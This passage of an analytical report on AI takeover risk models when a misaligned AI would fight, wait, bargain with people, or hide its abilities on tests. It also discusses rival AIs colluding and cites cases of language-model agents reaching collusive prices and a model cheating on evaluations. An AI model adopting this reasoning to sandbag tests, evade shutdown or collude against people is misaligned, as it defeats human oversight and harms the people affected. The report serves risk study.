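| 84.2% for all six | 36% | 84% |
| 95% for five, 30% for one | 23% | 95% |
| 100% for five, 30% for one | 30% | 100% |
| 95% for five, 60% for one | 46% | 95% |
| 95% for all six | 74% | 95% |

The first two AIs have the same average, but the uneven one is less likely to succeed at a takeover and more likely to succeed at a catastrophe that needs only its best ability. This holds generally, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are all equal. For a given average, unevenness therefore moves some of the danger from takeover to catastrophes that one strong ability could cause.

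The last row shows that a weakness can be misleading. If an AI improved at only one ability, from 30% to 95%, its chance of taking over would more than triple, but its average would rise by only 11 points.

Something like this may have happened in hacking. An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write code that exploits it. Epoch AI found that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos. In curl, one of the most heavily checked code libraries, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But earlier models could rarely use a flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, and Mythos often could. If poor exploitation skills had been holding models back, improving those skills would have made complete attacks much more likely, even if models got no better at finding flaws.

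The same case shows that few catastrophes need only one ability. "Hacking" involves at least two abilities, and a biological attack would involve many steps. The risk depends on how many steps have to succeed and whether the AI is good at all of them. Even the crucial capabilities Sotala lists are broad skills, though one of them might be enough for a major strategic advantage.

The meaning of a 30% chance of success also depends on why the AI fails. If it fails at random and can retry the whole plan without penalty, four attempts raise its chance from 23% to about 65%. If it fails because it lacks a necessary ability, more attempts won't help. Both kinds of failure are common in current models. According to Kelly and colleagues, roughly half of the shortfall on their strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only some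 of the time.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

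They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and some people would survive.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the team could not rule out extinction in this scenario or determine whether it was likely.

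Heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. RAND called the industrial gases a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what part AI would play.

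RAND found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction. It would have to aim for extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it and overlooking what it was doing, and keep running without human maintenance. An AI lacking any one of these would fail, the team concluded, and extinction was implausible unless someone intended it. Vermeer nevertheless thinks developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development and recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research.

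RAND's conclusion depends on whichever of the four requirements AI is furthest from meeting. Today that is probably the last one, because current AI systems rely almost entirely on people. This is good evidence that an AI that wanted to survive couldn't exterminate people soon.

It is much weaker evidence about smaller catastrophes. An AI that started a nuclear war wouldn't have to hunt down survivors. It wouldn't have to keep running either, if it had miscalculated or didn't care about its own survival. RAND's nuclear scenario fails as a route to extinction but could easily kill hundreds of millions of people. Methods could also be combined. RAND's report notes that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes hit the places where survivors gathered.

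The first requirement also fits badly with the argument about resources, in which the AI doesn't have to want people dead. RAND might reply that an AI would have to defeat people before it could take their resources. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. On this view, an AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. A commenter objected that RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and the reply was that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the rest.

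The Observatory is right that a takeover might require far fewer deaths than extermination, but it might not require fewer abilities. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy the country and make officials obey. An AI that bombed a city but couldn't govern one would cause a catastrophe without gaining control.

### Filling the gaps

An AI doesn't have to be good at something if it can get someone else to do it. RAND's pathogen scenario requires either human help or robots that can do many kinds of physical work. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people, so an AI that is good at hacking could obtain nearly any skill that is for sale.

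In the example with six abilities, suppose the AI hires someone who succeeds at the weak part 80% of the time, but hiring them has a 10% chance of exposing the plan. The AI's overall chance of success rises from 23% to about 56%. Hiring remains worthwhile until the chance of exposure reaches 62.5%. Checks on who orders dangerous materials or pays for laboratory work could therefore reduce the risk considerably, even if they don't catch every buyer.

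An AI could make up for some weaknesses more easily than others. If it couldn't count the objects in a photograph, it could pay a stranger a few cents to count them without revealing its plan. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools, so ordinary image software might also solve part of that problem. It would be much harder to hire someone to notice that a year-long plan rests on a false assumption, because that person would have to know the plan. The weaknesses that You and colleagues found, in rigor and in judging what is important, are mostly of this second kind, so they may protect people better than failures of vision do.

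People may also help an AI without being deceived. Sotala lists reasons why an AI's owners might let it act freely, including competitive pressure, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. The owners might put it in charge of a large company, whose staff could then do whatever it does badly. An AI that officially only gives advice could have much the same power if its advice had always been right and nobody wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. In crime or terrorism, the AI may instead supply an ability that a person lacks. Someone with a laboratory but little expertise would need only the AI's strongest ability.

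Other AIs are a less reliable source of help, because many of them have the same weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts the failures of 24 models on 522 visual tasks by cause. Among tasks that at least five models failed, the median task had 80% of its failures from the same cause. Kelly and colleagues describe one question about spatial relations that 15 of 18 models got wrong. Still, models differ enough for some cooperation to be useful. In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra ranks first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max ranks first outright in five.

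Physical work would be a smaller obstacle if capable robots were common. According to a RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI, millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In a separate RAND exercise, an AI acts through robots and drones and also through the control systems for water and power. It doesn't need robots to use those control systems, so skill at hacking can partly make up for a lack of physical abilities.

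### Warning time and hidden peaks

On a hopeful reading of this evidence, AI's weaknesses give people time. Agents that fail more than 70% of physics projects are unlikely to carry out a years-long plan against intelligent opponents. Meanwhile, people can see what AI does at its best and prepare for its weaker abilities to catch up.

How much time they have is uncertain, and some gaps are closing fast. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1% of attempts in *FrontierPhysics*, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the strict measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. An AI that is good at AI research might also help fix its own weaknesses.

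The opposing reading is that a mediocre average can hide a dangerous peak. An evaluator who looked only at the averages in the table would judge the first two AIs equally capable and miss that one is much better at its best ability. More specialized tests don't always solve this. Epoch AI explains that people first compared Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tests where scores were already close to the maximum, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder tests. Forecasts also underestimated progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. It cut that to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

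Uneven abilities do seem to make takeover less likely at present, provided that people track the weaknesses an AI can't hire someone to cover. But a moderately superhuman AI would often lose a long conflict anyway. Much of the danger comes from what it could do before losing, which depends more on its strongest abilities than on its weaknesses.

Hacking also gives a rough idea of how much time people have to prepare once a peak in AI ability is visible. Anthropic noticed what Mythos could do and restricted access to it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* reports that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking skills between those of two Claude models that came out four to seven months before it. If that delay holds, defenders have a few months to fix their software before everyone has the same tools. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws, but it is a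 short time to prepare for a new pathogen.

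## Would an AI that could lose fight, bargain or wait?

An AI that would probably lose a conflict with people could still have good reason to start one. If it expects people to shut it down soon anyway, it has little to lose by fighting. If it expects to grow stronger, it may do better to wait. If a fight would greatly harm both sides, it may prefer a deal. The choice depends on what the AI expects to happen if it keeps cooperating, as well as on its strength.

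### When confrontation pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the choice between cooperating with people and seizing control from them. The AI earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ, as in the tampering example. If it cooperates, people shut it down at each step with probability *p*, after which it earns nothing. If it confronts them, it gives up that step's reward and pays a cost *C*, but then runs forever. The two options are worth

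cooperation: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

confrontation: γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50 steps of reward, and confrontation is worth 99 minus the reward lost by fighting. The AI should fight if it would lose less than about 49 steps of reward by doing so. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, should fight only if it would lose less than about 3.7. An AI with γ at 0.5 would never gain by fighting, however likely shutdown was.

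Saklakov concludes that almost any misaligned AI would have an incentive to take control, citing a theorem by Turner and colleagues that most goals give an agent reason to avoid shutdown. The thresholds above don't support such a broad conclusion, because an AI may prefer to keep running and still expect to lose more than it would gain by fighting.

The model also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. That suits an AI with overwhelming superiority, but a moderately superhuman AI could lose.

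### Fighting when failure is possible

The following extension is this report's own, not Saklakov's. Suppose that confrontation succeeds with probability *q*, that failure leaves the AI with nothing, and that confrontation has no other cost. Confrontation is then worth *q*γ / (1 − γ), and the AI should fight only if

*q* > (1 − γ) / (γ(1 − γ(1 − *p*))).

The table gives the chance of success the AI needs when γ is 0.99. The last three columns each change one assumption.

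| Chance of shutdown per step | Success chance needed | If fighting also costs 10 steps of reward | If control doubles its reward | If it loses 90% of its reward without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | Never fights | 46% | Never fights |
| 1% | 51% | 61% | 25% | Never fights |
| 10% | 9% | 19% | 5% | 93% |

An AI that expects to keep running should fight only if it is nearly sure to win, but one that expects people to replace it within about ten steps should fight even at odds of ten to one against. An AI's restraint may therefore reveal little about its strength, and an attack wouldn't prove that the AI expected to win.

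Misaligned AIs may well expect to be replaced. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that a company would much rather own an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than by 40%. As developers get better at alignment, they have more reason to retire misaligned systems. But replacement matters less to an AI if its successor will pursue the same goals.

A more patient AI is more willing to gamble. At a 1% risk of shutdown, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the chance of success it needs from 51% to 9%, and raising γ to 0.9999 lowers it to about 1%. Cohen and Hutter's agent wants its camera to see a 1 forever, so it is about as patient as an agent can be. If it faces a constant risk of shutdown and sees no way to reduce that risk, it will gamble even when its chance of success is very small.

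In Saklakov's model, the AI earns the same reward after a takeover as before, so its only gain is safety. The last two columns drop that assumption. In the argument about resources, the AI would also gain whatever people had been using, which makes fighting more attractive. But an AI that depended on human workers would lose most of its productivity along with them. If it kept only a tenth, it would fight only if it faced a serious threat of shutdown and had excellent odds of winning. Dependence on people therefore deters attack even where people cannot retaliate.

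### Fear that justifies itself

People choose how readily they shut an AI down, and their choice affects whether the AI should fight or cooperate. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success if it fights. If people trust it and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, it should cooperate. If they are suspicious and the risk is 10%, the same AI, with the same goals and abilities, should fight. Either attitude therefore gives the AI a reason to act in the way that justifies it.

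Saklakov models this interaction as a game in which people either trust the AI or try to disable it first. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, peace is unstable, because people who understand its incentives will strike before it does. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible. Saklakov mostly hopes to achieve this through alignment, but mentions that institutions could also do it by making a takeover likely to fail or to leave the AI worse off.

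*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the same danger for the period before superintelligence, when people could still stop an AI. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to act on that fear. Each may have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

### When waiting is better

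In Saklakov's model the AI should either attack at once or never attack, because delay brings no advantage. Saklakov notes that this changes if the AI's chance of success grows over time. Suppose that an AI has a 60% chance now and expects to have a 90% chance in 20 steps. With γ at 0.99, its options have these values:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Attack now | Wait 20 steps, then attack | Never attack |
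|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 | 89 | **91** |
| 1% | 59 | **76** | 50 |
| 10% | **59** | 17 | 9 |

The same AI should cooperate, wait or attack immediately, depending only on how likely people are to shut it down. For the first 20 steps, a waiting AI behaves exactly like one that will always cooperate, so a long peace is weak evidence that the AI is safe.

A threat of shutdown can stop an AI from waiting until it is stronger, but partly by making an early attack more attractive. An early attack is more likely to fail, which is better for people if they can survive a failed attack. This helps little if the AI already has a major strategic advantage and its failed attack kills tens of millions of people.

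### The case for a deal

So far the AI has had only two choices, to submit to the risk of shutdown or to fight. Human enemies can usually bargain as well. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out a bargaining model in which war destroys some of what the two sides want, so some division of the undamaged whole would leave both better off than fighting.

Suppose that people and an AI are in dispute over resources worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability 0.4, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the AI and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to people. Both sides would therefore do better than war with any division that gives the AI between 0.3 and 0.5 and people the rest.

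The width of that range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. The AI's strength determines where the range lies but not whether it exists. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.8, peace would still be possible, but the AI would insist on a share of at least 0.7.

Weapons that could cause a catastrophe widen the range in the AI's favor. If war would cost people 0.4 instead of 0.1, they would rather give the AI 0.8 than fight, even though they would probably win. An AI with a major strategic advantage could therefore extract large concessions without attacking anyone, if its threats were believable.

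### Two ways to lose the deal

Overconfidence can remove the range of deals that both sides would accept. Suppose people correctly think that the AI has a 0.4 chance of winning, but the AI thinks it has a 0.65 chance. The AI now demands at least 0.55, and people will give at most 0.5. In general, no deal is possible when the AI's estimate of its chance exceeds people's estimate by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2. If both sides are too pessimistic about their own chances, a deal becomes easier.

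The other problem is that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms. Suppose that only a tenth of everything at stake is available now, and that the AI's chance of winning will soon jump from 0.4 to 0.9. Once that happens, people will get at most 0.2 in any bargain, because the AI can expect 0.8 from war. Even if the AI gave up everything today, people could expect at most

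0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

of the total. Fighting now would give them 0.5, so they should fight. Yet a permanent agreement that gave people 0.6 and the AI 0.4 would be better for both than war. It fails because nothing would stop the AI from reopening it later.

The size of the expected change matters. If the AI's chance were going to rise only to 0.6, people could get up to 0.55 by bargaining, and a deal would still be possible. The speed of the change also matters, because a gradual rise, unlike a sudden jump, gives the AI time to make further concessions.

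### Are people and AI likely to fail in these ways?

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to AI with roughly human-level power. He leaves out much stronger systems because the stronger side loses less in a war as the gap in power grows, until it has little reason to bargain. His analysis therefore covers moderately superhuman AI. It doesn't require the AI to have a state, since many wars are civil wars, and AI systems could fight one if they could coordinate well enough to threaten a government.

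Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, expects humans and an AI to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. There has been no earlier war to learn from, the fighting might take place mostly on computers, and biological weapons would be useless against software. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because the model cheated, which suggests that measuring an AI's ability is a real problem.

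Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal, since two equally uncertain sides could still make similar estimates of who would win. Goldstein gives three reasons their estimates might differ: AI and people may analyze evidence differently, each may bluff, and people may be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. Someone who is certain of beating the AI would offer it no more than 0.1, the amount they would lose by fighting and winning. An AI with a 0.4 chance of winning would refuse that offer.

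The argument about overconfidence seems the strongest of these. It is less clear that AI and people would reason differently in ways that cause wars, because current models learn much of what they know about conflict from human writing. Both sides could also use the same AI tools to simulate a war.

Goldstein's case for expecting shifts in power is more persuasive. AI improves with more data and computing, some abilities have appeared suddenly, and AI increasingly helps to build its successors. He compares these shifts to the rise of Athens, which frightened Sparta into war. In a more recent example, Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 before Iraq could grow stronger.

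Some bargains would change the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who agreed to let it improve itself. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the territory has an advantage in the next war. Off-switches and self-improvement, the two things that people and a misaligned AI would most want to negotiate about, may therefore be among the hardest to settle.

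### Why a war might not stay small

If a war did start, both sides would usually do better to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by limiting the war only if the other side does too.

Human enemies often solve this problem with boundaries that both sides recognize without discussion, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These work partly because each side has something similar to lose. A country may spare enemy cities to protect its own, but an AI may have no cities, no civilians and no fear of a pandemic. Its data centers may be inside human cities, where people couldn't bomb them without killing other people.

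Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. People could give AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster they would destroy if AI systems destroyed that city. The list would deter only an AI that valued those particular clusters, and an AI with copies of itself elsewhere might not value them.

His other, less exotic proposals include better measurement of AI abilities and limits on how fast those abilities grow. Limiting that growth would address the commitment problem most directly.

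### Halting development

Stopping AI development is a peaceful alternative to a preventive war. Mohseni analyzes it with a second version of the bargaining model described earlier. In this version, people and an AI reach an agreement, and people then decide whether to let the AI become more capable and independent. If they do, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position. Otherwise, the agreement continues.

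People halt AI progress when they expect a later agreement with the AI to be worse for them than the present one. Halting is often a loss for both sides, since a more capable AI could produce enough to leave everyone better off. If the AI could commit in advance to giving people a share of what it later produces, they would halt progress only when continuing could not leave everyone better off.

In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. Wasteful halts occur in 65% of the combinations of later independence and bargaining power when the AI doesn't care about people. The figure rises to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, because a fairly well-aligned AI gives people such a good deal at first that they have more to lose from its growth. The figure then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. The rise in the middle is a useful warning that good experiences with today's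 AI could be a sensible reason to resist building a stronger one, though these percentages aren't forecasts.

A commitment would have to bind an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such commitments early, while people can still refuse to continue. A moderately superhuman AI would have a reason to agree at that stage, because it can't yet take what it wants and would lose its future gains if people stopped.

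### Hiding strength

People can halt at the right time only if they know how capable the AI is. Mohseni shows that a policy of halting any highly capable AI gives such an AI a reason to perform badly on tests. Let *V* be the value to the AI of continuing, η the probability that testers detect the deception, and ζ the cost of hiding. The AI gains by hiding if

ζ < (1 − η)*V*.

Suppose an AI values continuing to operate at 100, and testers catch 60% of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then has an expected value of 40, so the AI should hide its ability whenever it would lose less than 40 by doing so. An aligned AI has the same reason to hide if it values continuing to operate, perhaps because it wants to go on helping people. Testers therefore couldn't treat concealment as proof that an AI is misaligned, or a poor test score as proof that it is weak.

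This result requires highly capable AIs to be fairly rare, because people would stop trusting low scores if such AIs were common. Suppose people gain 1 unit from letting a weak AI continue and lose 4 units on average from letting a highly capable one continue, and testers catch half of the deceptions. People should then trust low scores only if at most a third of AIs are highly capable.

The model also assumes that people let every weak AI continue. In practice, developers replace weak AIs with better ones, so an AI that hid too much of its ability might cause the shutdown it was trying to avoid. It would have to appear capable enough to keep without frightening anyone. Uneven abilities might make that easier, because an AI could do well on commercially useful tasks and badly on tests of hacking.

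Hidden strength also makes bargaining harder. In the earlier example, people who believe that an AI has a 0.1 chance of winning a war will give it at most 0.2, but an AI whose real chance is 0.4 wants at least 0.3. It could get a better offer by revealing its strength, but that might persuade people to shut it down. Goldstein worries that each side will bluff about its strength, and Mohseni's result suggests that an AI may have more reason to look weak if it could still lose.

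### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose to change these incentives through law. They argue that people and AI currently face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. AI companies own their systems and are free to switch them off or retrain them, so a misaligned AI has strong reason to resist. Its resistance then gives people more reason to attack it.

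In an example with invented payoffs, peace is worth 6 to each side. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 8 and the opponent gets 0. If both attack, each gets 2. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whether its opponent stays peaceful (8 rather than 6) or attacks (2 rather than 0).

Threatening the AI with further punishment doesn't help much, because it already expects people to turn it off. Salib and Goldstein also reject a simple right not to be shut down. People couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting that right as AI grew more powerful, and it might not be worth enough to the AI to prevent an attack. Such a right is roughly zero-sum, since people lose whatever the AI gains from it.

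One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. People might then sell an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Courts could enforce billions of ordinary bargains like this, but not a treaty in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Each bargain would give both sides more to lose in a war.

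Suppose trade is worth 0.5 a year to each side, and both value next year's trade at 90% of this year's. All future trade is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, which raises the value of peace from 6 to 11. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings only 8, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and peace is stable if each side trusts the other to keep it. Peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack.

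The proposal would also make punishment effective, because an AI that owns property can pay fines and has plans that a penalty would disrupt. Salib and Goldstein think political rights, by contrast, are probably unnecessary.

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that this would work for every AI. In a passage that Mohseni quotes, they set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking. In the example, if the AI's gain from trade falls to 0.1 a year, all future trade is worth only 1 to it. Peace is then worth 7, less than the 8 it would get by attacking, so the dilemma returns. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep trade valuable for longer than many people think, but Mohseni replies that the gains disappear as the AI stops depending on people.

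The rights seem best suited to a moderately superhuman AI that still needs human workers. Even then they carry a risk, because an AI with money can buy the skills it lacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI could use the rights to gain power, but they expect the rights to do more good than harm wherever they make a difference. This is more plausible if people can trace what the AI buys.

### Rights and the off-switch

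Property rights could also conflict with the power to shut an AI down. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing they need to exist and of their weights, the learned numbers that determine how they behave. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, it would extend legal personhood even to superintelligence, arguing in part that AIs would value a system that protects them from one another.

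In the extended version of Saklakov's model, if such protection lowers the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, an AI needs a 92% chance of success before it should fight, up from 51%. But the protection also gives the AI time to grow and computers that people can't lawfully take away, so an AI that expected to reach a 95% chance of success would wait.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AIs rights need not outlaw shutting them down. Human rights often conflict, and legal systems resolve those conflicts by balancing one right against another, so an AI could have a right to due process without being immune to shutdown. Due process could reassure a well-behaved AI while leaving a dangerous one under threat, which a uniform risk of shutdown can't do. But a hearing that takes weeks is too slow for an AI that can break into a computer network in hours. An emergency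 power to suspend an AI first and hold the hearing afterwards might help, provided that the AI trusted people to switch it back on.

### Would an AI have any reason to take over?

Barnett thinks a violent takeover is unlikely, partly because other AIs would stand in the way. He also argues that even an AI that could win would have reason to take over only if that were better for it than getting rich through trade and compromise within the law. War wastes resources and risks defeat, and the weaker people are, the less an AI gains by removing them. Barnett has put the chance of a catastrophic takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%, though he thinks one may be much more likely in the very long run.

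The bargaining model partly supports him. As long as fighting causes losses, some peaceful division is better for both sides than war, but it may not be a good one for people. If the AI would win with probability 0.95 and would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resources by fighting, people can keep at most 15% in a peaceful deal. That might be enough if AI had made the resources ten times as productive, but otherwise it could be far too little.

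Critics reply that the losses from war could be trivial compared with the prize. An AI that hoped to build across the solar system might accept a 50-year setback on Earth. Some deals would still be better than war for both sides, but a small disagreement could rule them out. If each side would lose only 0.01 by fighting, the range of acceptable deals in the original example shrinks to between 0.39 and 0.41, and a disagreement of more than two percentage points about the AI's chance of winning is enough to eliminate it. A moderately superhuman AI would usually lose more than that, because it still depends on much of what a war would destroy.

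People may also be more of a threat than Barnett allows. As long as they can build new AIs with different goals, they could create a powerful rival even if they were weak themselves. And laws protect property only while someone is willing and able to enforce them. Those with the most military power have often seized other people's property or taxed it heavily. But Barnett thinks that AI would inherit human laws and institutions, unlike the separate societies that met during European colonization. He also doubts that even the colonization of Africa was very profitable for Europeans.

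The most serious reply is that a misaligned AI with a large advantage might expect to lose it soon. Powerful AI might help people make rapid progress on alignment, and aligned AIs would then compete with the misaligned ones. In the example about waiting, an AI with a 60% chance of success and a 1% risk of shutdown did best by waiting for its odds to improve. If it expects its odds to get worse, its best choice is to attack at once, which is worth 59, compared with 50 for cooperating.

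A peaceful transfer of power might be too slow to prevent conflict. If AIs came to own most of the world's capital within a few years but had no political voice, governments would be strongly tempted to take it back, and the AIs would know that. Barnett accepts that this is a real problem and recommends institutions flexible enough to offer AI systems better terms before they conclude that they can get them only by force.

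## Do other AIs protect people or add to the danger?

Barnett expects other AIs to resist a violent takeover. They might well have reason to, since an AI that took everything would take what they have too. But they might also do best by making a deal with each other at people's expense.

### Why an AI might want a counterweight

Suppose that people hold 60 units of resources, a strong AI holds 25 and a weaker AI holds 15, and that the two AIs could defeat people together but not separately. If they split the winnings evenly, the weaker AI ends up with 45 units and the stronger one with 55. The contest function with a decisiveness of 3 then gives the weaker AI about a 35% chance of winning a war between them, with nobody left to help it, so it might be safer siding with people. The stronger AI could offer it a larger share, but the weaker AI would need 35 of the 60 units just to make the two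 equal.

An AI may also fear the AIs it could create. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) builds an economic model around that fear. In the model's "jungle" economy, anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants paperclips starts with no power but can use resources to gain it. If each increase in power brings in more resources than it took to gain, the AI keeps gaining power until it is the strongest agent and owns everything.

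Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power takes an AI that specializes in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem people had when they switched it on. The specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI, would not care about paperclips, and would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's. The paperclip AI therefore never switches on the specialist. It still creates AIs that do research, since they can't seize anything, and gets its resources by trading.

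Gans argues that the specialist would keep some power and resources in reserve even if its goal were to collect resources for the paperclip AI, because it could never be sure it had finished. But he accepts the objection that an AI able to improve itself directly while keeping its original goals wouldn't need a specialist.

The model also assumes that the specialist is certain to keep what it takes. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI can make 10 tons of paperclips by staying weak, or 100 if it creates a specialist that turns out to be loyal. It should take the risk if the chance of loyalty is above 10%. The agent guarding its camera, if the camera is already 99.9% safe, should create a helper only if the chance of loyalty is above 99.9%. Gans's argument therefore works best for AIs with bounded goals, which already had less reason to fight over resources.

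Cohen expects the opposite. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he describes an AI that secretly creates a helper to protect its reward, so that switching off the original achieves nothing. Cohen and Gans disagree largely about whether an AI could build a helper it trusts. A moderately superhuman AI might find alignment about as hard as people do, which favors Gans's view. But even if the AI wouldn't switch on the specialist, a company racing its competitors may do it.

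### When rivals would rather deal with each other

In Thompson's case of rival AIs, people could move their production to whichever AI took less. Mohseni shows that if several AIs bid for human cooperation, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from winning. People then get a share of 1 − θ of all resources, where θ is how independent the AIs are of people. That share is half if the AIs are 50% independent but only 5% if they are 95% independent, and adding more bidders doesn't change it. Copies of one model, or AIs that one developer runs, may not bid against each other at all, because they may bargain as a single party.

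Whether copies have the same interests depends on their goal. Copies of a paperclip AI share the goal of making paperclips, so they have no reason to fight. Two copies of the camera agent each want their own camera to see a 1, so they could fight over energy. But copies also reason alike. If one concludes that now is the time to attack, thousands of others in the same situation may conclude it at the same moment without communicating.

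AIs with different goals could still be better at making deals with each other than with people. The forum post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that they may be able to make commitments that humans can't. An AI might use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that another AI means to keep its word. Or it might hand its future decisions to a successor trained to honor the terms. A side that is growing stronger can't otherwise credibly promise to keep to today's terms, and such commitments could solve that problem between AIs, but not between AIs and people. They could also lead to war if, for example, one AI locks in a demand for 50% of a resource and the other locks in a demand for 70%. People could suffer badly in that war even if they had no part in the dispute.

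Some developers hope to use AIs to supervise other AIs. In one proposal, recursive reward modeling, each agent works for the approval of a less intelligent agent, and agents of about human level work for ours. Cohen argues that this wouldn't make a dangerously advanced AI safe, citing an argument about multiple agents from his paper with Hutter and Osborne. The supervisor is another part of the process that delivers the agent's reward, so the agent might deceive or bypass it.

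This is less of a problem with an AI that can't take over the world. In the earlier tampering example, a 1% chance of detection per step was enough to make honest work the better choice, if detection ended all reward. A supervisor doesn't have to be smarter than the agent to catch it 1% of the time, but it does have to report what it finds.

### Do AI agents collude?

Economists have long known that competitors can have reason to cooperate against their customers. As *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out, collusion can be an equilibrium among self-interested agents that meet repeatedly. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit of 1 per round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. If sellers discount the next round by γ, as in the tampering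 example, colluding is worth (1/*n*) / (1 − γ) and cheating is worth 1. Collusion can therefore last if

γ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers can keep prices high with a γ of only 0.5, while ten need 0.9. More rivals do protect the customer, but less so when sellers are more patient (a higher γ). With γ at 0.95, as many as 20 sellers could keep prices high.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested two language-model agents with that degree of patience. In all ten runs of the 2026 experiment, the agents settled on a stable price of about $1.80, after 195 rounds on average. The researchers describe this price as collusive, and the agents' written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding a price war. Coordination was more explicit in a commercial simulation. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed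 common prices to rival agents and later observed that "my pricing coordination worked."

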